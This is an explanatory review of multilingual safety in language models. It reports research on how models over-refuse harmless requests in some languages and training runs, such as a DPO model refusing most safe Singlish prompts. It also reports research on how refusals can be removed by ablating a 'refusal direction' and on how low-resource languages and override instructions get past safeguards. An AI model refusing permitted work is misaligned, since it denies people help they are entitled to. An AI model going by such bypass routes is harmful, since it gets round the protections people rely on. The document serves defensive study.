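If a model understands a harmful request and still doesn't refuse it, the next place to look is inside the model. As it reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers average these lists over many harmful prompts, average them over many harmless ones, and subtract:

direction = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

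The result is a pattern called the refusal direction. Researchers can then score any new prompt by how strongly the model's activity shows this pattern. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer when the pattern was removed, and that they refused harmless requests when it was artificially strengthened. The pattern therefore helps cause refusals. Treating refusal as a single pattern is still a simplification, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports.

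The name "refusal direction" is also slightly misleading, because the calculation compares harmful prompts with harmless ones and may capture the model's recognition of harm as much as its decision to refuse. Aziz and colleagues calculate the same difference and call it a harmfulness direction.

### A shared pattern in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated the refusal direction separately in several languages, using English prompts translated into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The directions were nearly parallel. The direction calculated in English, German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusals in the other languages much as it did in its own, across different scripts and language families.

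The models were not equally safe across languages, despite the shared pattern. Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The three models compared failed to refuse between 57% and 83% of the Yoruba prompts, and the pattern had less effect on their answers in that language.

Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so the shared pattern often responds too weakly. Their measure of separation only partly supports this. English scored highest in all three models, but in Llama 3.1 Yoruba scored higher (0.32) than German (0.22), even though the model refused all but 3.5% of the German prompts. They attribute Yoruba's score to its prompts forming compact groups, which raises the score even when the groups lie close together. If so, the score is not a reliable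 way to tell which languages are at risk.

### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English pattern in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated questions from an English safety test called Do-Not-Answer, and native speakers corrected the translations. They then calculated how much of the English direction reappeared in each language:

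retained share = (E · T) ÷ (E · E) × 100

E is the English direction, T is the same difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the other language, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If T were identical to E, the share would be 100%. If it pointed the same way but were half as long, the share would be 50%. An unrelated pattern gives zero and an opposed one a negative number. These are the shares for the literal translations:

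| Retained share (%) | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 shares are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Llama's share for Swahili. Native speakers who read the models' answers also noticed that Llama refused more reliably in Swahili than in the other three languages.

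Their notes suggest more than one cause. Qwen2.5 drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba when asked something in Twi, and it produced corrupted script in Amharic. It may not have understood the requests. Mistral, however, complied with one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Both teams tested small Llama and Qwen2.5 models, so the choice of models can't be the main difference, but the two studies had no low-resource language in common. Wang, Wang and colleagues claim a shared pattern only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably. They treat Yoruba as an exception and warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Twi and Hausa are such languages.

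A third study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), connects the two. It repeated the 2025 experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In the table, a higher separation score means a clearer difference between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model.

| Language | Joshi class | Harmful prompts not refused (%) | Separation score |
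|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and had a similar influence on refusals. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly unrelated to the English one and had no reliable influence, even in their own languages. But the English direction still affected refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. When Ivanova strengthened it, the share of prompts not refused fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So a language can partly share the English direction.

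A close relative with plenty of data may help, as Russian perhaps does for Belarusian. It evidently isn't enough, because Tajik does badly despite being largely mutually intelligible with Persian, although Tajik is written in Cyrillic. The rates for Bashkir and Tajik are also uncertain. They count every answer that isn't a refusal, including irrelevant ones, so some of the 92% may be confused answers rather than help with the request. No native speaker checked the translations either.

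How much of the English pattern survives may depend on the layer measured. Ivanova found that Bashkir activity came closest to the English direction much later in the network than English activity did, while Tajik activity came closest earlier. Oppong and colleagues calculated their main figures at the same layer for all languages, so they may have missed some of the overlap. They also had no comparison language in which these models refuse well, such as German, so it is hard to judge how alarming a share of 5% is or how reassuring 27% is.

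### Recognising harm without refusing it

Aziz and colleagues disagree more sharply. They tested Swahili and Amharic in the same two model families and concluded that the models detect the harm. They took a direction from ten high-resource languages and measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher along it than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. But harmful and harmless prompts both scored lower in low-resource languages, so although harmful prompts still usually ranked above harmless ones, fewer of them reached the level associated with refusal.

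Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a weak signal can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. That doesn't explain the negative shares in the African test, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The prompts are a likelier reason, because Aziz and colleagues compared blunt harmful instructions with everyday tasks, which differ in wording as well as in harm.

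Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a simple classifier to detect harmfulness from a model's activity on English prompts, then applied it in nine other languages. When the harmless prompts were everyday tasks, the classifier ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly on Qwen2.5, scoring 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, the score was still 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern.

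Some of the fall could come from translation. A look-alike prompt depends on the exact sense of a word, which a translation good enough for everyday tasks can easily lose. Balani and Panda compared Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, whose prompts kept their meaning about equally well when software translated them and then translated them back. The score fell by 0.208 in Telugu but only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, translating back with the same system can hide its mistakes, and no native speakers checked the prompts.

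The way a model splits words may matter too. Qwen2.5 uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which could spread the meaning over many fragments. But it uses slightly more tokens in Hindi than in Amharic, and it did far better in Hindi. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of word-splitting from that of resource level.

The best evidence that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse comes from languages it knows well. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages, in English and five of the Indian languages. They matched each harmless prompt with a harmful one. In the middle of the network, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was nearly the same in every language, with a similarity of about 0.90 between English and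 the Indian languages (1 would be identical), though the signal was stronger in English.

The activity that accompanied an actual refusal was almost unrelated to this difference, appeared later in the network and varied more by language. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 subnetworks, called experts. In the middle of the network, each Indian language shared with English five to seven of the ten experts most closely tied to harmful prompts, but at the end it shared at most two. A request in Tamil can therefore register as harmful without triggering the refusal it would trigger in English. Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of overlap in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they traced the whole sequence only in Sarvam-30B.

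The more common failure also depends on the model. Aziz and colleagues used the harmfulness score to prompt refusals, then looked at the harmful requests that the models still answered. In Gemma 2, the score had failed to mark 93.7% of these requests as harmful. In Qwen2.5, it had marked 67.8% as harmful, but the model answered them anyway. Llama 3.1's failures were split about evenly between the two types. A diagnosis made on one model therefore may not apply to another, even for the same language.

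### Concepts foreign to the culture

Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite each translated question with local idioms and settings. This tested whether unfamiliar concepts were the main reason for the missing refusals, in which case the local versions should have engaged the English pattern much more strongly. Instead, the retained share was slightly lower for the local version in ten of the 12 combinations of model and language, and it never changed by more than 3.2 points. Inside the models, the two versions produced almost the same difference from harmless prompts.

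Culture can still matter for particular requests, as the mismatches in some MultiJail prompts suggest. Poor translation had only a weak effect on that test. Neither problem can explain why a model answers most harmful requests in Amharic.

### Models that are least safe in English

A lack of data can't fully explain why safety differs between languages. The Grok models and a few others gave their highest share of unsafe answers in English, which has the most text for pretraining and the most safety examples. Misunderstanding in the other languages was too rare to explain Grok's result.

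One reason is that more text in a language makes a model better at understanding requests and recognising harm, but also at writing detailed and useful answers. These abilities should mostly produce better refusals if safety training is thorough, but more capable harmful answers if it is weak. The Grok versions that answer at once fit this explanation. They were least safe in English, and their general safety averaged −0.36 in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 0.92 across all the models. DeepSeek's model doesn't fit, since it was also least safe in English but rarely gave unsafe answers overall.

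Greater ability can't be the whole story for Grok either, because in low-resource languages it typically refused, and wasn't trying to help and failing.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the internal mechanism, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Such choices could affect languages unequally. For example, a developer that wants fewer needless refusals might train mainly on English examples, which would make the model more compliant in English and leave it more cautious elsewhere. If this hypothesis is right, the model should also refuse more harmless requests outside English. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and several models did in the Korean test by Lee and colleagues. If Grok refused harmless requests equally often in English and Bengali, the hypothesis would fail, and the cause would have to lie in how the model handles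 harmful requests in particular.

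## Making a model safer in more languages

A developer can change the instructions a model receives, train it on new examples, or screen its conversations with a second model. The effort required ranges from writing a single sentence to assembling training data in dozens of languages. All of these methods can lower the rate of unsafe answers by making the model refuse more often, so a lower rate is hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal.

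### Instructions in the prompt

Wang and colleagues instructed ChatGPT, in English, to think in English before answering in the user's language. They hoped that refusals learned in English would take effect before the model wrote its reply. They tested the instruction on about 600 prompts per language, covering three types of harm from XSafety.

| Unsafe rate (%) | Russian | Chinese | French | Japanese | Average |
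|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 13.0 | 15.2 | 15.4 | 23.7 | 16.8 |
| With the instruction | 2.7 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

The instruction prevented about four-fifths of the unsafe answers in Russian but only a seventh of those in Japanese. The Japanese drop was about 20 answers, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues note that translation from English was also best for Russian, so the method may work best in languages that a model translates well from English. That would make it least useful in low-resource languages, but they didn't test any.

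The instruction adds a few tokens to each request, and a company can use it without access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so the instruction's effect on harmless requests is unknown.

A developer with access to the weights can also edit a model without retraining it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method that changes a small set of weights so that the model's internal activity on harmful requests in a low-resource language is more like its activity on requests it refuses in a high-resource language. Another method copies layers from a safety-trained model into a model specialised in the target language. Both reportedly improved safety with little loss of general ability, though the researchers tested the first in only eight languages.

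### Self-Defence

Deng and colleagues proposed Self-Defence, in which a model generates its own multilingual training data:

1. People write a few English examples. Some pair a harmful request with a safe reply, and others pair an ordinary request with a useful reply.
2. The model generates more English examples of both kinds.
3. The model translates them into each target language.
4. The developer trains the model on all the languages together.

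The test used 50 English examples, 15 of them about harmful requests, and their translations into the nine other MultiJail languages. After training on these 500 examples, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When prompts included an English instruction designed to defeat the safeguards, training lowered the rate from 80.92% to 60.00%. The training therefore reduced unsafe answers by a much larger proportion for ordinary speakers than for people trying to misuse the model.

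As Deng and colleagues raised the share of harmful requests in the training data from none to all, the model became safer but lost some general ability, becoming less accurate on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense. They suspect this happened because the generated refusals were too brief, and suggest training on replies that explain the danger and try to dissuade the user. These tests don't measure over-refusal, however, because a model can answer them correctly and still refuse an innocent question about medicine.

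Self-Defence also depends on how well the model translates. Careful filtering can help. Lemofouet and colleagues report that in one Hindi project, training on 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues' training comparison suggests that even good translations may achieve little in a language the model barely knows.

### Templates with harmless twins

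Translating English examples also leaves out local harms, such as slurs or extremist groups that English speakers rarely mention. The ETH Zurich team behind *How I Aligned Your Model* built a larger dataset, MSafeTemp, that includes them. It started from 2,500 harmful English prompts for training and related tests, and 200 from HarmBench for evaluation only. Models did nearly all the work:

1. One model finds the words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks. A second model checks that the resulting template still makes sense.
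2. The first model translates the template, and the second checks the language and the position of the blanks. Two paraphrases bring the total to three templates per prompt and language.
3. The first model fills the blanks directly in the target language. Each template gets up to five harmful versions, so one English prompt can produce 15 in each language.
4. The same blanks also receive harmless words. In an invented example, a question about where to buy an illegal drug becomes a question about where to buy a spice. This is the prompt's "harmless twin".
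5. For some prompts, the model fills a blank with a local group, institution or event from a "cultural card", a list generated for each language.
6. The second model checks the finished prompts for meaning, fluency and harm.

The training collection and its related tests contain about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, about 207,000 of which are harmless. The HarmBench collection has about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages. No English prompt used for training has a translation or variant in the tests.

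Safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them. Some refusals that the test counts as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable.

The team trained four small open models in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which about 10.5% of the training consisted of refusals, 16% of answers to harmless requests that accompanied them, and 73.5% of general instructions. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), used pairs of the model's own answers, one better than the other. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

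loss = −log σ(β[log(P(better) ÷ P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse))])

P is the probability that the model gives an answer, and P₀ is that probability before this stage. The function σ is the logistic function used in item response theory, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

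The next table compares the models before training, after fine-tuning and after both stages. The unsafe and over-refusal rates are averages over the non-English languages in the HarmBench collection, and the maths score is from GSM8K, a set of school problems.

| Model | Unsafe (%): before / fine-tuned / both | Over-refusal (%): before / fine-tuned / both | Maths score: before / both |
|---|---|---|---|
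| Apertus (8B) | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B) | 2.3 / 3.0 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 13.5 / 6.0 | 80.2 / 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 68.5 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo also became much safer, but it refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. All four models lost 7 to 16 points in maths, which the team attributes partly to the general instructions in the training mix.

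These rates are less certain in languages with less data. The model that judged the answers agreed less with another judge model, Llama Guard 4, in low-resource languages (Cohen's kappa of 0.31) than in English (0.53). However, two other judges also rated fewer answers as unsafe after training for both models they checked, Apertus and Llama.

### Languages and harms that training reaches less well

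The improvement extended to 16 languages that the training data left out. Llama's unsafe rate in those languages fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost exactly as in the languages it was trained on. But the averages hide some failures. In this table, each cell gives the unsafe rate before and after both stages of training:

| Unsafe, before / after (%) | In the training data? | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
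| Swahili | yes | 13.9 / 1.4 | 20.3 / 1.0 | 16.8 / 2.6 |
| Yoruba | yes | 26.7 / 1.2 | 15.7 / 2.6 | 20.4 / 2.4 |
| Amharic | yes | 31.8 / 1.3 | 5.8 / 23.1 | 15.3 / 3.6 |
| Hausa | no | 11.1 / 6.9 | 19.4 / 6.0 | 8.7 / 3.6 |
| Zulu | no | 12.4 / 9.7 | 16.7 / 3.2 | 26.9 / 6.4 |
| Welsh | no | 9.3 / 1.3 | 4.1 / 2.6 | 10.7 / 1.7 |

Safety improved a lot in Swahili and Yoruba, which were in the training data, even though web text in these languages is scarce. It improved less in Hausa and Zulu, which were not in the training data, especially for Apertus. A developer that wants to protect speakers of these two languages therefore probably needs training examples in them. The models did well in Welsh without any Welsh examples, perhaps because they were already better at Welsh or because the training data included more languages that resemble it.

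Olmo became four times as likely to answer harmfully in Amharic after training, which its average improvement would not show. The model may have barely been able to write Amharic before training and then learned to give usable answers, some of them harmful.

*How I Aligned Your Model* argues that English safety training helps less with harms specific to a culture and in languages with extremely little data. A model can learn the general form of a refusal from English examples, but it can't recognise a local slur or extremist movement that it has never learned about.

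Most models gave fewer unsafe answers to the localized prompts than to the translated ones. But when the team changed only the names in the prompts, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours found with either version appeared in both, so a test without local names would have missed many of these failures.

After training, Apertus's unsafe rate on localized prompts fell to 0.1%, even in languages absent from the training data. The local harms tested came from lists that one model wrote and another checked, so harms that neither model could identify may be missing.

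### Training on preferences

DPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, which are scarce and often poor in low-resource languages. *MPO* (2025) proposes a way to rely less on them. It uses the "reward gap", which measures how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. A model usually has a wide gap in English, so MPO trains it to match that gap in other languages. This produced wider gaps than DPO did in every language tested.

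A wider gap did not lead to fewer unsafe answers in a later test. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares publicly released versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, including one trained with MPO and another trained on RefusEU, a set of refusals in 12 European languages from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026).

| Unsafe rate on MultiJail (%) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
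|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| MPO | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| MSafeTemp, both stages | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| RefusEU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In the low-resource languages, the MPO version gave about eight more unsafe answers out of 945 than the original, so the two were probably equally safe. The original model already had low rates of unsafe answers, which left little room for improvement.

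More surprisingly, the RefusEU version gave no unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, although its training examples were all in European languages. Either its refusals transferred almost perfectly or it had started refusing nearly everything, and unsafe rates alone aren't enough to determine which. The RefusEU paper reports that larger models lost little of their ability, while smaller ones struggled, especially in low-resource settings.

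### The Singlish experiment

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off in Singlish, an English-based creole of Singapore that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used local forum posts to build 25,000 training prompts, half safe and half unsafe, and a test set of the same size. They then tried several ways of training SEA-Lion, a Llama-based model for Southeast Asian languages.

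Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. The safe prompts had a single answer each, so KTO could use them while DPO could not.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts (%) | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
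| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

DPO reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning followed by KTO, but the DPO model refused more than two-thirds of the safe prompts, which would make it useless as a chatbot. KTO also caused heavy over-refusal when Lim and colleagues removed the safe examples from its training data, so the lack of such examples in DPO's training explains much of the problem. The best method lowered general ability by about 3%.

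They describe the result as a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate. The toxicity and refusal rates in that row add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of the answers must have counted as both toxic and refusals. Perhaps the toxicity detector flagged offensive words that the model repeated while refusing.

### Training that made models less safe

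Safety training can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Lemofouet and colleagues tried to teach open models to refuse unsafe requests by training them on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They report that the share of successful attacks rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points.

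The distillation paper gives three connected reasons for the damage. Some of the teacher's answers were borderline, which made it unclear what the students should refuse. The students also picked up and amplified the teacher's weaknesses, and learning the new answers made them forget some of their earlier safety training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage and made two models safer than they were originally, but their reasoning still suffered.

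Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which safety-tuned models became less safe after training on only harmless examples in a new or invented language. A team that adapts a model to Hausa or Khmer therefore has to repeat the safety tests afterwards, in the old languages as well as the new one.

### Guard models

A guard model screens messages without changing the chat model, but the operator has to run it on each one. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, covers 119. Both learned largely from machine translations of English safety data, so the number of languages they cover is weak evidence of how well they work in each.

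Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on hateful statements that contain no slurs or swear words, and on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. In the table, "missed" is the share of hateful statements that a model let through, and "blocked" is the share of harmless ones that it flagged. The Hindi text is in Latin letters, as in much informal writing online.

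| Missed / wrongly blocked (%) | Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0 / 41.3 | 8.6 / 26.2 | 0.7 / 60.7 |
| Spanish | 19.3 / 48.9 | 9.3 / 30.5 | 4.3 / 63.5 |
| Mandarin | 27.9 / 40.0 | 24.3 / 23.0 | 5.7 / 61.2 |
| Polish | 42.1 / 43.5 | 18.6 / 31.1 | 2.9 / 63.9 |
| Arabic | 49.7 / 43.4 | 63.4 / 28.7 | 15.9 / 69.0 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 72.1 / 22.7 | 77.1 / 19.9 | 40.0 / 56.7 |

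PolyGuard missed very little harmful content in most languages, but it blocked more than half of the harmless statements in every language. The larger Qwen3Guard blocked fewer harmless statements but missed more harmful content. Neither works well for Arabic speakers. PolyGuard blocked more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more harmful content in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

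Each of the three models flagged hateful and harmless Hindi statements at nearly the same rate. The two Qwen3Guard models flagged fewer than 30% of either kind, while PolyGuard flagged more than half of both. Someone who looked only at wrongly blocked speech would still conclude that all three models treat Hindi speakers best. A simpler toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful Hindi statements, so the script itself does not make detection impossible.

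These rates don't predict how often a guard model would block ordinary conversation, because the harmless statements were deliberately difficult. The models' developers also built them to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. None of the 11 languages in the full test is low-resource. PolyGuard's score didn't drop in the African languages of UbuntuGuard, but it was already poor in English.

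A guard model built for one region can work better than one built to cover as many languages as possible. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore that did better than commercial moderation services on 17 tests. Adding carelessly translated training data made the classifier worse. They also cite evidence that, for most low-resource languages, translating a message into English and classifying the translation works better than using a multilingual classifier. However, translation adds a step for every message and can lose the harmful meaning.

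A guard model's benefit also depends on whether it fails on the same messages as the chat model. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky Bengali prompts and the guard misses 40% of harmful answers overall. If the failures are unrelated, 4% of the prompts will still get a harmful answer past the guard. If both models fail on the same Bengali expressions, the figure could be close to 10%.

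### Checking for over-refusal

The simplest check is to send harmful and harmless requests in the same language, before and after the change, and subtract one refusal rate from the other:

separation = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Separation is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. In the Singlish experiment, it was 9.1 points before training, 23.3 after DPO and 98.6 after fine-tuning and KTO. Both trained models refused more than 90% of unsafe prompts, but only the model trained with fine-tuning and KTO reliably distinguished them from safe ones.

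Evaluations should still report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately, because models with different problems can have the same separation score. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones gets the same score as one that refuses 90% and 40%. Evaluations should also count invalid answers separately.

Testing only in English can miss an increase in over-refusal after safety training. After the MSafeTemp training, Olmo still refused about 10% of harmless English twins, but its refusal rate for harmless twins in the other languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

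Measured over-refusal depends as much on the choice of harmless prompts as on the language. After the same training, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, an English test, but fell from 7.4% to 2.6% on one set of multilingual twins. A model judge rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts harmful, so many of the added refusals may have been correct. Native speakers should therefore remove doubtful prompts before the test. The set should also include everyday questions, since a model can handle matched twins and still refuse a parent's question about medicine.

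Detecting small differences between languages takes large samples. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 prompts in each will show, on average, a 9.2-point gap between the best and the worst by chance. Detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others takes about 200 prompts per language, and a five-point difference takes about 800. The harmful and harmless prompt sets each have to be that large.

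A model can have low rates of both unsafe answers and over-refusal, at least on some tests. On the HarmBench collection, Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts and refused 3.5% of the harmless twins. GPT-OSS-20B had the same unsafe rate but refused 31.8% of the twins. On the other collection, Qwen's unsafe rate was similar, at 0.3%, but its over-refusal rate was 17.0%.

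## Deciding whether to release a chat model in a language

An accurate unsafe rate isn't enough to decide whether to release a model in a language, because the decision also depends on how many people will use it, what they will ask and what they would use if it weren't available. Developers decide first, but a hospital that buys a chatbot or a regulator that reviews one needs the same information.

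### From a rate to a number of unsafe answers

A simple multiplication estimates how many harmful answers reach a language's users:

unsafe answers = users × requests per user × share of requests that are risky × unsafe rate

The table compares two invented languages over one month.

| | Language A (low-resource) | Language B (high-resource) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | 1 million |
| Requests per user | 50 | 50 |
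| Share of requests that are risky | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe rate | 10% | 2% |
| Unsafe answers | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe answers per 1,000 users | 10 | 2 |

Language A has 100 times as many unsafe answers as language B, because it has 20 times as many users and five times the unsafe rate. Halving language A's unsafe rate would prevent 100,000 unsafe answers a month, while reducing language B's rate to zero would prevent 2,000.

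The total can mislead too. A third language with 300 million users and an unsafe rate of 1% would have 300,000 unsafe answers a month, more than in A, although each user would face a tenth of the risk that speakers of A face. A developer who looked only at totals would keep working on the largest languages and leave speakers of A with the worst protection.

The share of risky requests is usually the least certain number, because researchers rarely have records of what real users send. If speakers of A sent risky requests a tenth as often as the table assumes, they would receive 20,000 unsafe answers. The unsafe rate measured in tests may also differ from the rate for real requests. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that tests built for high-resource languages seldom reflect how people in the Global South often mix languages and discuss local politics, religion and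 migration. A developer can improve both estimates with a sample of real conversations, but a buyer or regulator may have to ask the developer for the figures.

Exposure can also grow while a model gets safer. If new training halves A's unsafe rate but makes the model useful enough to triple its number of users, the number of unsafe answers rises by half.

### Risk beyond a language's speakers

This calculation applies to ordinary speakers. For deliberate misuse, the language in which the model is least safe matters most, even if only 50,000 people speak it, and the victims may live anywhere.

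For this reason, Yong and colleagues recommend reporting a model's result in its worst language as well as its average, and they recalculated the XSafety results this way. ChatGPT had the highest average share of safe answers over ten languages, 85.6%, compared with 82.2% for PaLM-2. But ChatGPT's share fell to 62.6% in its worst language, Bengali, while PaLM-2's lowest was 70.1%, in Japanese. On these figures, a buyer worried mainly about misuse would prefer PaLM-2, and one serving English and Spanish speakers would prefer ChatGPT. A model's worst result is partly due to chance, though, so it needs confirming with a second set of prompts.

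Leaving a language off the official list doesn't remove the risk, because the model can still respond to prompts in it. Vij and colleagues note that one of the two models in the government institutes' joint test officially supported only English but could answer in other languages. Zhang and colleagues also found that some models were least safe in English, and restricting low-resource languages would do little to prevent misuse of those models.

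### Wrong health information

Refusal tests use harmful requests, so they miss the harm that wrong answers to innocent questions can do. Rina Chandran (2026) reported on this wider problem for Rest of World in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*. A summary by Digital Trends gives examples from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, in which software confused smallpox with syphilis and turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

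Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) report the same errors in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, which is probably the source of these examples. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge instructions. Native speakers labelled the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the labels.

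The translation failed to preserve the meaning of 46.6% of the hospital sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences. One Amharic translation omitted the name of the antibiotic from an instruction to take it twice a day. Another translation reversed an instruction to put no weight on a limb. A warning to call the doctor after gaining five pounds became a warning about five kilograms, more than twice as much.

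These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Nigatu and colleagues deliberately included many sentences that changed meaning when Google Translate translated them and then translated them back. They did this to study varied errors. They also tested translation software, not a chatbot. There is a little evidence that chat models make similar mistakes. Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small test with the hospital's interpreters, in which both ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

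A chatbot can also misunderstand the patient. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes an AI model that took an expression for "waters have broken" to mean "thrown away water". A woman who writes this may be in labour and need help quickly. If the model replied about spilled water, a refusal test would not detect the error.

Such errors could easily outnumber unsafe answers to harmful requests, because health questions are far more common. Suppose 1% of requests in language A concern health and the model gets 5% of those dangerously wrong. That would add 500,000 harmful answers a month to the 200,000 in the table. A release test therefore needs to include ordinary health questions and have clinicians who speak the language review the answers.

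### The release options

A developer can choose among several options between full release and none, and can combine some of them.

| Option | What speakers get | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The whole service | Users bear the cost of errors that testing missed | Languages with good results on harmful, harmless and health questions |
| Release with added filtering | The service, with some messages blocked | The filter may also be weak in that language | Languages in which native speakers have tested the filter |
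| Published list of tested languages | The service, with a warning about untested languages | People can still use the untested ones | Alongside any other option |
| Answering through translation | Answers that the model wrote in English | Errors can enter in both directions | Low-risk subjects in languages that software translates well |
| Withholding | No service in their language | People lose help or turn to another tool | Languages the model can barely write, and emergency services it can't handle |

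Filtering helps most against content that is harmful no matter who reads it, such as a slur. Guard models make many errors in some languages, and they aren't designed to detect when an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

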